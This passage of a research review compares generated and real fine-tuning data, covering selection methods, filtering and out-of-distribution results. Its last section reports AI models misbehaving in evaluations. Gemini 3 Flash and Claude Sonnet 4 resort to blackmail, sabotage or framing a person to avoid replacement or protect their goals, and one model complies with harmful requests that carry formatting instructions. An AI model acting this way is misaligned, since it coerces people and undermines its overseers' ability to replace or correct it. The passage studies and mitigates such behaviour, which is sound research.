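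Du and colleagues also report conflicting numbers. With 30% generated data, the main model's accuracy on GSM8K is 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another, for what appears to be the same condition. Their claim that a model becomes overconfident before its accuracy falls depends on the higher figure. Their formula for the safe share of generated data gives 10.6% for the smallest model and 15.8% for the largest, but the text gives 15% and 27%. They also describe Self-Instruct as using about 10% generated data, although nearly all of its data was generated. These errors make the study an unreliable basis for choosing a mixing ratio.

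### Simulated users

The variety of human responses matters most when the goal is to imitate people. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent trying to train a model to respond as real users would. When they prompted a model to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, it gave a balanced answer. With a better prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post, responded emotionally, or analysed why Reddit was becoming more political.

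The Stanford researchers then trained one model on 10,000 generated responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using reinforcement learning that rewarded responses similar to the target. The reward rose steadily on generated data but barely moved on real data, and the researchers switched to real data.

This comparison shows that generated responses are easier to imitate. Wu and Khatua report each model's reward only on its own kind of data, so their results don't show how a model trained on generated responses performs with real users. They infer that the gains would probably not transfer.

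In *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning on real data made out-of-distribution performance worse, and adding some generated text recovered part of the loss. The researchers collected 216,000 responses from 26,000 users and tested mostly on posts from a later period than the training data. A judge model scored how well each simulated response matched the user's real one. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5 out of 100 before training, 6.5 after fine-tuning on real responses, and 8.6 when the training data also included model-written thoughts leading up to each real response. The best method, which trained the model to work out a user's stance and emotions before responding, reached 13.2.

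### Narrow variety and a single generator's style

Researchers who find that generated data does worse often blame its lack of variety, and generated text is less varied in several respects. Schaffelder and Gatt kept the questions in Dolly but replaced the human answers with answers from language models. The generated answers were about three times as long, and their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the dataset grew. Their semantic diversity was only slightly lower, at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 for the human answers.

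Using several generators might restore some of the variety. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama 3.1 models on answers from either one Llama model or four models by different developers. The models trained on several sources were better at predicting human-written text. They also favored their own summaries less when acting as judges, although training on human answers reduced that preference further. Using several small generators seemed to reduce the risk of harmful responses to harmful requests, while using several large ones seemed to increase it.

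None of these measures is task accuracy, so the study can't show that training on data from several generators produces a more capable student. The number of generators also wasn't the only difference between the conditions, because the single generator was always a Llama model, like the student. Single-generator students therefore trained on text much like their own, while the others had to learn unfamiliar styles. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effects of other differences between the generators.

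In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 models write YouTube comments, using one model or several per video and sometimes assigning topics and attitudes found in the human comments. Human comments were still the most varied on every measure. They then trained a small classifier to recognise emotions in comments and tested it on human ones. Its average F1 score over the emotions was 0.64 when trained on human comments, 0.63 on comments from one model, 0.62 on comments from several, and 0.64 on comments from several models with assigned topics. Adding generated comments to the human ones gave 0.66. Large differences in variety had almost no effect on the classifier's score.

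Ashok and May's results also count against the simple explanation that generated data does worse because it is less varied. In three of their four fact-verification datasets, at least 9% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with no more than 5.5% of the generated ones, yet the generated data still did worse. Variety probably matters when the training set must cover behaviour that the test requires, as with simulated users or the missing instruction-following examples in the rebuilt OLMo set. The general diversity of the text seems to be a poor guide to whether the training set covers that behaviour.

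### Questions unlike users' questions

Generated questions can also differ from those people ask. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied a system that answers questions by searching a collection of articles. Real queries averaged 7 words and generated ones 10 to 20. Expanding queries with a language model before searching raised the share with a relevant result by 33 percentage points on one set of generated queries and 14 points on real ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), generated questions were designed to have answers in the documents, while nearly half of the real ones needed live data or an admission that the system couldn't answer.

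Newer models have not closed this gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares how people and models behave as users in coding conversations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from real user behavior was 0.32 for a sample of real users and between 0.63 and 0.68 for nine models simulating users, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These studies concern evaluation and simulation, and none of them tests how much training on the generated questions hurts a model. Their findings make a shift between training and use likely, but such a shift does not necessarily hurt performance much. Banerjee and colleagues generated the users' turns with an 8-billion-parameter model that was assigned random personas, and training on those turns still worked well on human chat requests.

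Real questions have patterns that can make existing data look better on an in-distribution test. Ashok and May found that people mostly wrote questions whose answers lie near the start of a passage, while GPT-3.5 drew on the whole passage. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a system that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on real queries and 0.233 on generated ones. A student model trained on real queries could learn to favor popular pages and lose the benefit as soon as users' interests changed.

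### Answers that are easier to learn

The mechanisms so far mostly explain why generated data might do worse, but a fourth favours it. Student models learn more easily from answers written the way they would write them. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B had much lower perplexity on model-written answers, even those written by a different model, than on human ones, and that training on stronger models' answers gave better results. Schaffelder and Gatt found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, whose median perplexity was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human ones.

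Model-written answers usually spell out more steps, so the effect of their familiar wording is hard to separate from that of their better content. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much each contributes on in-distribution tests. A Mistral model scored 44.3% on GSM8K after training on the human solutions, 49.7% after training on reworded versions of them, and 61.7% after training on new solutions from GPT-4. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, training on the plain correct option gave 77.2%, while training on GPT-4's answers gave 66.2%. Written-out reasoning apparently helps in mathematics but can hurt on tasks that call for a quick judgement.

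*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) also found that generated answers to existing questions beat the original answers on every dataset it tested, probably because their formatting and reasoning were better. Generating new questions as well slightly lowered scores on one dataset, a number puzzle. The benefit in these studies comes mainly from replacing the answers.

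Wu and colleagues report the most informative results on OOD performance. They extended their MBPP comparison of human solutions with a model's own, described earlier, to MATH and to other models, including Gemma 2 2B, and added human solutions that the model had reworded. The table gives the average change in scores on tasks outside the training data, relative to the model before fine-tuning.

| Model and training task | Human solutions | Reworded human solutions | Model's own solutions |
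|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38% | −3% | −8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −37% | −14% | −2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −35% | −5% | +3% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14% | −1% | 0% |

Rewording the human solutions removed most of the damage to OOD performance, so wording accounts for most of the OOD advantage of generated data here. Rewording helped little on the task being trained, where scores fell in all four cases with human solutions, fell in three of the four with reworded solutions, and rose in all four with the model's own solutions.

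Generated data clearly did better on OOD tests in these experiments but worse in Ashok and May's. One difference is answer length. A solution to a programming or mathematics problem has many tokens, and training on their wording can shift the student away from how it wrote before, whereas the answer in fact verification is a single label. With so little answer text, generated data has no advantage in wording to offset weaknesses in its claims or labels.

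Training on answers to which the student already assigns high probability changes it less. This suits a model that can already do most of what the developer wants, but it is a drawback when the developer wants behaviour that models rarely produce, such as the mockery in real Reddit comments. Teaching that behaviour requires text to which the student assigns low probability.

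## Experiments that generate data and then select from them

Developers who train on model-written data can select the existing examples the teacher model builds on, choose among several generated answers to the same question, or discard generated examples that would harm training. Researchers who combine generation and selection usually report better results than with generation alone, but the generated data often accounts for most of the gain and selection for only a point or two. Most of them also use examples of the task they test on to guide selection, so their scores are weak evidence about transfer.

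### Choosing the seeds

The teacher usually starts from existing examples, so a developer can steer it by choosing them. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* describes a loop that uses the student's own answers to make the choice:

1. The student answers every question in a seed set.
2. A scoring rule ranks the questions, and the researchers take the top 1,000.
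3. The teacher writes one new question from each of these, then works out an answer step by step.
4. The researchers add the 1,000 new examples to those from earlier rounds and fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on all of them.
5. The new student answers the seed questions again, and the next round begins.

If the researchers picked the seeds at random in step 2, the student's answers would not affect what the teacher wrote, so random selection is equivalent to generating the whole set in advance.

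The best scoring rule does not require correct answers. The student generates an answer $\hat a$ by always choosing its most probable next token, and the score is its loss on that answer, $\ell(\hat a \mid q)$. A high score means that the student was unsure at many steps. Uncertainty was also the best selection rule in the language-inference experiments, where it was used to select training examples directly.

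The researchers tried the loop on four reasoning datasets, with a different student for each. ProntoQA tests logical deduction, and Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. The scores are for the uncertainty rule.

| Dataset | Student | Seed questions | Generated examples | Student's final score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 7,473 | 10,000 | 80.6 | 94.9 |
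| MATH, levels 1 to 3 | Llama 3 8B | 3,504 | 10,000 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| ProntoQA | Qwen1.5 7B | 2,880 | 8,000 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| Game of 24 | Qwen2.5 7B | 2,217 | 6,000 | 85.0 | 22.6 |

Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more generated examples to match the best rule, depending on the dataset. Rules that required more compute did no better overall. In one, the teacher also answered each question and graded both answers from 1 to 10. This rule used far more of the teacher's tokens and beat the other rules less often than the uncertainty rule did. Another used a reward model, a separate model that rates answers, and did worse than random selection on Game of 24 because the reward model favoured long answers. Picking the questions that the student got wrong worked well on three datasets but did much worse than random selection on GSM8K.

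Choosing seeds gives only loose control over the generated questions. The loss on a single seed poorly predicted the loss on the question the teacher wrote from it, but across batches, harder seeds reliably led to harder questions.

On Game of 24, the student ended up far better than its teacher, and seed choice cannot explain this. The teacher created new examples by changing numbers in solved puzzles. For instance, it took 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24 and replaced 13 and 8 with another pair whose product is 104, such as 26 and 4. A program then confirmed that the result was 24, so the training answers were correct even though the teacher could rarely solve such puzzles itself.

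All four tests use held-out questions from the same dataset as the seeds, so the experiment doesn't measure out-of-distribution transfer. It shows that choosing seeds well reduces the amount of generated data needed for a task the developer already has examples of.

Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *Use Random Selection for Now*, included an OOD test. They started with only 20 examples per label on eight classification datasets covering sentiment, news topics, paraphrases and language inference. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each wrote five new examples for every existing one. The researchers compared eight rules for choosing which examples to put in the generator's prompt, along with random choice and a prompt with no examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, on the results. The OOD test used another dataset for the same task, such as restaurant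 and shop reviews for a model trained on tweets.

Eight datasets, three generators and three random draws of the starting examples gave 72 cases. The table shows how often some of the ten options ranked first.

| Examples in the prompt | Best in-distribution | Best OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 |
| Random | 16 | 8 |
| Easy and ambiguous ones | 11 | 8 |
| Generated outliers | 10 | 23 |

For the last option, the generator writes a batch of examples, and the ones least like the rest go into the prompt. If all ten options were equally good, each would win about seven cases, so 23 wins is probably more than luck. However, the gains were small. The winner was significantly better than the better of the two baselines in only 6 of the 23 cases, and averaged over all cases, the selection rules changed scores little or lowered them.

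On the language-inference data, where the outlier rule did best, Cegin and colleagues found 4,480 distinct three-word sequences in 100 examples generated from outliers, against 4,430 when the prompt used random examples. This small difference doesn't support their suggestion that outliers make the generated text more varied. They recommend random selection as the default.

This study had less to select from than the loop above, which chose 1,000 seeds from several thousand. It also left out uncertainty-based rules like those that did best in that loop, because earlier work had found them no better than the alternatives. The two results are therefore compatible, but only the less encouraging one includes OOD tests.

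### Keeping the most probable answer

Models learn more easily from answers they could have written themselves, and a developer with several answers to each question can use this to choose among them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose GRAPE, which keeps the answer to which the untuned student assigns the highest probability:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{R}(q)} p_{\theta_0}(a \mid q)$$

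Here $\mathcal{R}(q)$ is the set of candidate answers to question q, and $\theta_0$ is the student's parameters before fine-tuning. Unlike the perplexity rules for selecting data, GRAPE leaves the set of questions unchanged, so it cannot shift the mix of topics, though it could still shift the style. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, so the rule as written would tend to favour short answers.

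In the first experiment, the researchers had six models write roughly ten extra answers to each of about 80,800 questions in programming, mathematics and logic, then discarded the wrong answers. Each score below is an average of nine results on programming and mathematics tests.

| Student | Original answers | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
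| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Every student model scored higher after fine-tuning with GRAPE than with the strongest teacher's answers. GRAPE's large lead with Qwen2.5-7B over the original answers is doubtful, though. That model's score of 45.1 is based on nine results, and the two on TheoremQA are identical to those for Llama 3.2 3B, which suggests a copying error. Without TheoremQA, the lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.4.

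In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used existing answers instead of generating new ones. They collected 350,400 questions that had at least two answers each in the public training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, for a total of 1.03 million answers. This is closer to pure selection, although language models wrote many of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 over six results when fine-tuned on the answers GRAPE selected, 32.8 on randomly chosen answers, and 34.2 on all the answers. GRAPE's lead over random selection was 3.8 points with Mistral 7B and 2.5 with Qwen2.5-7B.

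None of these tests is labelled OOD. The comparisons also leave out the untuned models, so they can't show whether GRAPE reduces forgetting, which is part of its rationale. The closest thing to evidence is the results on BBH and MMLU, where GRAPE's lead over random answers was 1.0 and 1.4 points for Llama, 2.3 and 1.4 for Mistral, and −0.1 and 0.2 for Qwen. Most of the average gain came from MATH, programming and chat.

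More familiar answers are not always better. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, had it write answers, and trained a fresh copy of it on those answers. Average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original answers for all three student models they tried. They attribute this to a loss of variety, but a small model may also write worse solutions than the larger models that supplied the other answers.

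### How much generated data helps

GRAPE's selections depend on the student model but not on the rest of the training set. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* uses a linear model to work out how the value of a generated example depends on the data already in that set.

The student in this theory predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a weight and adding up the results. The labels on the real examples are correct on average but noisy, with variance σ². The generated labels have extra noise of variance τ² and also a systematic error, such as a tendency to round down. Consider one direction in the space of features, meaning a particular combination of them, and let s be the share of the training information in that direction that comes from generated data. Under some simplifying assumptions about the errors, the generated data lowers the test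 error in that direction by

$$w\left[\sigma^2 s - \tau^2 s(1-s) - \eta^2 s^2\right]$$

where w measures how much the direction matters on the test and η² is the squared systematic error multiplied by the amount of real data in that direction. The first term is the benefit of more information, and the other two are the costs of noise and of systematic error.

Take σ² = 1, τ² = 0 and w = 1, so that the test error with real data alone is 1. The improvement is then:

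| η² | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.50 | −1.76 |

When the systematic error is small, more generated data always helps. When it is moderate, the best share of generated data is half. When it is large, a little generated data helps slightly, but a lot does far more harm than good. Because η² includes the amount of real data, the same teacher error does more harm, relative to the benefit of the extra information, when the developer already has plenty of real examples. Generated data is therefore safest when real data is scarce.

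For OOD tasks, the theory implies that if the real data does not cover a direction at all, the student cannot separate the correct pattern from the teacher's systematic error, because both fit the generated labels equally well. For example, if a developer has no real questions about tax law and the teacher consistently misstates a threshold, nothing in the rest of the training set would reveal the mistake. Generated data has the most to add on topics like this, but a filter needs some correctly labelled examples from them to catch such errors.

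The researchers' selection method therefore uses a probe set, a few hundred labelled examples of the target task. For each generated example, it estimates how much one training step on that example would lower the loss on the probe set:

$$h = -\,g^{\top}\Delta\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

Here Δθ is the parameter change from that step, g is the gradient of the probe loss, and H approximates the loss's second derivatives, which LESS leaves out. The method then builds the set one example at a time. The k-th example is the unused one, among the 2k candidates with the highest h, that most increases coverage of inputs like those in the probe set.

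The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had already been fine-tuned on 2,048 real GSM8K examples. The pool held 4,096 generated solutions to other mathematics problems, 65% of them verified as correct. With a budget of 128, the method scored 87.3% on held-out GSM8K questions, compared with 86.1% for the strongest rival, a filter based on estimated influence, and 85.2% for coverage alone. The lead over the influence filter is 13 questions out of 1,024. At a budget of 512, the method tied with the influence filter, but its lead over coverage alone widened to 3 points. This fits the theory's claim that a filter must account for errors in the answers as well as for the inputs.

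The method found useful examples in a pool from outside GSM8K, but it was guided by a probe set of 512 GSM8K examples, and the test also comes from GSM8K.

### Filtering during training

A score that a developer computes before training may be out of date halfway through. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, filter the generated data while the student trains, using a method they call FROST. At every step the student receives a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones. FROST keeps a running average of the gradients on the real examples, $\hat R$, and scores each generated example by how well its own gradient agrees:

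$$u_i = \hat R^{\top} \nabla \ell(s_i)$$

If the average score of a generated batch is close to or moderately above that of recent batches, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it drops the lowest-scoring quarter and any extreme outliers at the top. A test with images supports the upper limit. Batches with very high scores gave a quick early gain, but accuracy after 30 steps was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for moderate batches.

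For language models, the researchers tested FROST on writing SQL queries. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on 8,659 human-written examples from Spider, a public benchmark, and 34,636 generated ones. The score is the share of Spider's development questions for which the model's query returned the right result.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real examples only | 57.1 |
| Real and all generated | 64.8 |
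| Real and a random 79.6% of generated | 64.1 |
| Real and 79.6% of generated, chosen by GREATS | 65.3 |
| Real and 79.6% of generated, chosen by FROST | 65.7 |

GREATS is an earlier method that also selects data during training. Adding the generated data raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and filtering it added another 0.9. Filtering raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.8% on the hardest questions but lowered it from 56.9% to 54.6% on the next hardest.

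Selection mattered more when the generated data was bad. The researchers also tried FROST on a production system that predicts whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase or a sign-up. The generated examples paired real purchases with guesses about which advertisement had prompted them. Training on all of them raised the system's error by 0.211% compared with training on real data alone. Dropping 30% or 70% of them at random only partly reduced the harm. FROST dropped 36% and lowered the error to 0.096% below that of training on real data alone. This system is not a language model, but the result matches the linear theory, in which a large systematic error makes generated data harmful unless a developer limits or filters it.

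FROST uses the gradients of the real training data as its guide, and its SQL and advertising tests both come from the same source as that data. To protect performance on other tasks, a developer would need to include real examples of those tasks in the reference data, which the FROST experiments did not do.

### Rewarding the generator

*OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the influence score that came second in the GSM8K comparison, using it to improve the generator's instructions rather than to filter its output. A small model, the prompter, reads a source document and writes a rubric, a set of criteria that a good question and answer about the document should meet. The generator, Qwen3-235B, writes an example to match. The researchers then use the LESS formula to estimate the example's influence on a validation set, and train the prompter by reinforcement learning to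 write rubrics that lead to higher scores. If an example fails basic checks of format and safety, the prompter receives a small penalty instead.

To check whether influence predicts accuracy, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned models on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 generated examples. A curve fitted to the influence scores explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. Similarity between embeddings of the generated and validation data predicted accuracy poorly.

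The experiments applied the method to the humanities, using passages from 223 well-reviewed books, and to medicine, using clinical guidelines and research abstracts. The student model was Qwen3-8B. The table shows the humanities results alongside the best score achieved on each test with any of nine existing datasets.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Best existing dataset | OptimSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
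| MMLU-Pro, history | 22.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| SuperGPQA, history | 20.8 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, humanities | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| DROP | 45.7 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| BBH | 35.6 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| HellaSwag | 35.7 | 83.0 | 78.1 |

The validation set consisted of history questions from MMLU-Pro, the benchmark where OptimSyn had its largest lead. DROP (reading comprehension), BBH and HellaSwag lie outside the humanities, so they count as OOD tests. OptimSyn led on DROP and trailed on BBH and HellaSwag, although beating the best of nine datasets on every test is a high bar. The student improved greatly on all three, but it also did so when trained on several of the existing datasets. Most of that improvement probably comes from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting model had only been pretrained.

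The medical results are weaker. OptimSyn beat the existing datasets on one of six tests and tied on another, MedQA. The tie is less reliable evidence because the researchers used the official MedQA test questions as their validation set. The paper's text describes decisive wins on the medical parts of Humanity's Last Exam and on HealthBench, but other datasets score higher on both in its table.

### An agent that rewrites its own recipe

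Influence scores require access to the student's gradients. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) instead judge each generated question by how well two models answer it. An agent built on Kimi K2.6 gives a source document to a question writer, then has a weak solver (Qwen3.5-4B, which is also the student) and a strong solver (Qwen3.5-397B) attempt the question. If their scores don't fit the desired pattern, the agent tells the question writer what went wrong and asks for a new question. The researchers compared this loop with writing each question once, using the same models and sources.

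Autodata trains the student with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The student attempts each question several times, a judge model grades the attempts against a rubric, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The generated data supplies questions and grading criteria but no answers to copy, so the wording of answers, which explained much of the advantage of generated data in earlier experiments, does not affect the results.

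The researchers accepted a question about a computer science paper if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Questions written in one go were too easy, with the two solvers averaging 70% and 68%. With the loop, which took an average of 6.6 rounds per accepted question, the weak solver's average fell to 46% and the strong one's rose to 77%. The researchers trained one copy of the student on 1,300 questions written in one go and another on 1,300 questions from the loop, then tested both copies on held-out questions of both kinds.

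| Student | Test on one-go questions | Test on loop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Trained on one-go questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Trained on loop questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The copy trained on the harder questions did better even on the easier ones, which matched the other copy's training data. This is a real but narrow distribution shift, because both sets of questions come from the same collection of papers and the same question writer. The same judge also supplied the training rewards and graded the tests.

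Harder questions were not always better. The legal questions generated in one pass from court opinions were too difficult. The weak solver averaged 16% and often scored zero on every attempt, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to reward. The loop raised that average to 28% by making the questions easier. Raoof and colleagues did not adjust difficulty to the student in this way, which may be why they saw no reliable benefit from having a model make agent tasks harder.

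The legal test, PRBench, is a separate benchmark. Training on 2,800 loop questions raised the student's score on it from 0.280 to 0.441, compared with 0.377 after training on one-go questions and 0.404 for the untrained strong solver. GPT-5 graded the answers, and a second judge gave the same ranking. But PRBench also shaped the training data, because the agent's judge could consult statistics on the solvers' PRBench performance when deciding whether to accept a question. The loop also cut the average question from 1,569 characters to 900, closer to PRBench's short prompts, so part of the gain may come from matching the test's format.

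Kulikov and colleagues then used a second agent to improve the first. It read records of failed attempts, edited the first agent's instructions, and kept an edit only if it raised the share of generated questions that separated the two solvers. Over 233 attempts, that share rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One successful edit required questions that a solver could not answer without reading the paper. Another removed penalties for errors from the rubrics, because the penalties were often applied wrongly and lowered the strong solver's scores. The reported gain is in the rate of usable questions and does not show that a student trained on them performs better.

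Only the third task, problems in mathematics and physics, has a separate benchmark that the researchers describe as out-of-distribution. The training questions are model-written, and that test consists of 2,113 problems from existing benchmarks. The figures are the share of correct answers over eight attempts per problem.

| Training data | Held-out generated problems | OOD benchmark |
|---|---|---|
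| None | 68.7 | 50.4 |
| 9,000 one-go problems | 71.1 | 51.1 |
| 9,000 loop problems | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| Both, 18,000 problems | 71.4 | 51.2 |

The loop's gain over the untrained student fell from 3.2 points on the generated problems to 1.0 on the OOD benchmark, and its lead over one-go questions fell from 0.8 points to 0.4. When trained with the loop, the student solved 59.9% of the OOD problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 60.1% when trained on one-go questions. *OpenThoughts* found that, among the best sources of mathematics questions, it hardly mattered whether people or models wrote them. Here, the way a model wrote the questions also made little difference to OOD scores.

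The researchers attribute about half of the gain in accuracy to shorter reasoning. The student hit its 65,536-token limit on 23.8% of attempts before training and on 4.1% after training on loop problems. Shorter reasoning could help on any long problem, whatever the training questions were about.

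## Behaviour that carries over from fine-tuning data to unrelated situations

Fine-tuning changes how well a model answers questions and also how it behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Developers want good behaviour to carry over to situations that no training example describes. To correct an unwanted behaviour, a developer can delete the examples that seem to cause it, a form of selection, or have another model write new answers to the questions in those examples, a form of generation.

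### Deleting examples or replacing answers

According to *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, most of the safety-relevant behaviour of Gemini models comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Even so, filtering the fine-tuning data often doesn't remove unwanted behaviour. The team investigated why in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026).

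The researchers studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after fine-tuning. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. It doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents with that date. And it resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario where a model working as a company's email agent learns that it will be replaced. They considered seven explanations for why filtering might fail:

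| Explanation | Why deleting flagged examples would not help |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | Weak versions of the trait pass the filter and lead to stronger ones |
| Subliminal learning | Examples unrelated to the trait can still carry it |
| Persona from pretraining | Some examples identify the model as Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining examples still fit an assistant that has the trait |
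| Gaps in the questions | No question covers the situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining |
| Bad questions | Certain questions cause the trait, whatever the answers |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait |

To narrow these down, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to the same 10,000 questions, drawn at random from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. One set was the original, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with the original ones, and the fine-tuned model's rates generally followed those of the model that wrote its answers. For these two traits, the answers therefore matter more than the questions or the pretraining. Negative emotion fell when the questions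 changed, whichever model answered them.

The researchers then looked for small groups of questions that mattered most. For 734 of the 10,000 questions, Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to only those questions with the original ones, the date confusion disappeared. When they deleted those questions instead, it barely changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 questions that had led either model to role-play.

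A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with no example of how to treat a date, so it does whatever best fits the remaining answers. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. A developer could make the same replacement by selection only if the pool already held several teachers' answers to each question, as GRAPE's does.

The experiment also illustrates a risk of generated data, because the traits came from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Replacing those answers helped only because the other teachers lacked the traits.

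The post is an informal update on one student model, and the researchers guessed which groups of questions to test. The blackmail result is less specific than the date result, because almost every replacement they tried changed the blackmail rate. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-dataset questions that one of the models had refused to answer raised the rate.

### When filtering works

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues tested deletion on more behaviours. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, then looked for the examples responsible for seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a judge model, with measures of the model's internal activity, and with gradient-based estimates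 of influence. Removing the top 10% or 25% rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% that ranked highest for this behaviour did not make the model use the phrase less. Stripping all the bold formatting from the training data did not reduce how often the model used bold.

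Filtering reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Refusal was also the only behaviour that did not appear when the researchers trained on coding problems alone. They suspect that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours from conversations with assistants it saw before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out. If so, selecting different examples could not remove them.

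Filtering also works when someone has added the harmful data on purpose. Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked worst cut that rate to 0%, while removing 6,000 at random cut it to 13.9%.

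Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a more natural case. Training on 378,000 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire measured how the model's internal activations differed between the two answers in each pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this matched the difference between complying and refusing. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on such pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the refusal, reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered the model's performance in grade-school mathematics. As in the Gemini experiment, showing the model the opposite behaviour worked better than removing the bad examples.

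Twenty language models had written the answers in those pairs. Removing every answer from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%, which suggests that a developer who knows which model wrote each example can select data on that basis.

### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

Developers also fine-tune models to instil behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Its main test put a model in three fictional situations where it could protect its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

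The researchers first had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, keeping only those where a judge model confirmed that it had behaved well. Next, they had Claude answer under extra instructions about ethics and transparency, which they removed before training. These answers explained why the model wouldn't cheat, rather than only showing it doing its job. Finally, they tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval.

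| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good answers selected by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers written under extra instructions | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come close to comparing selection with generation, although the answers in both are model-written and both sets were filtered. Choosing the best of the model's default answers helped much less than generating better ones, and results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 conversations.

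Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on cases like those in the test can be worse than useless, because it hides a problem without fixing it. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

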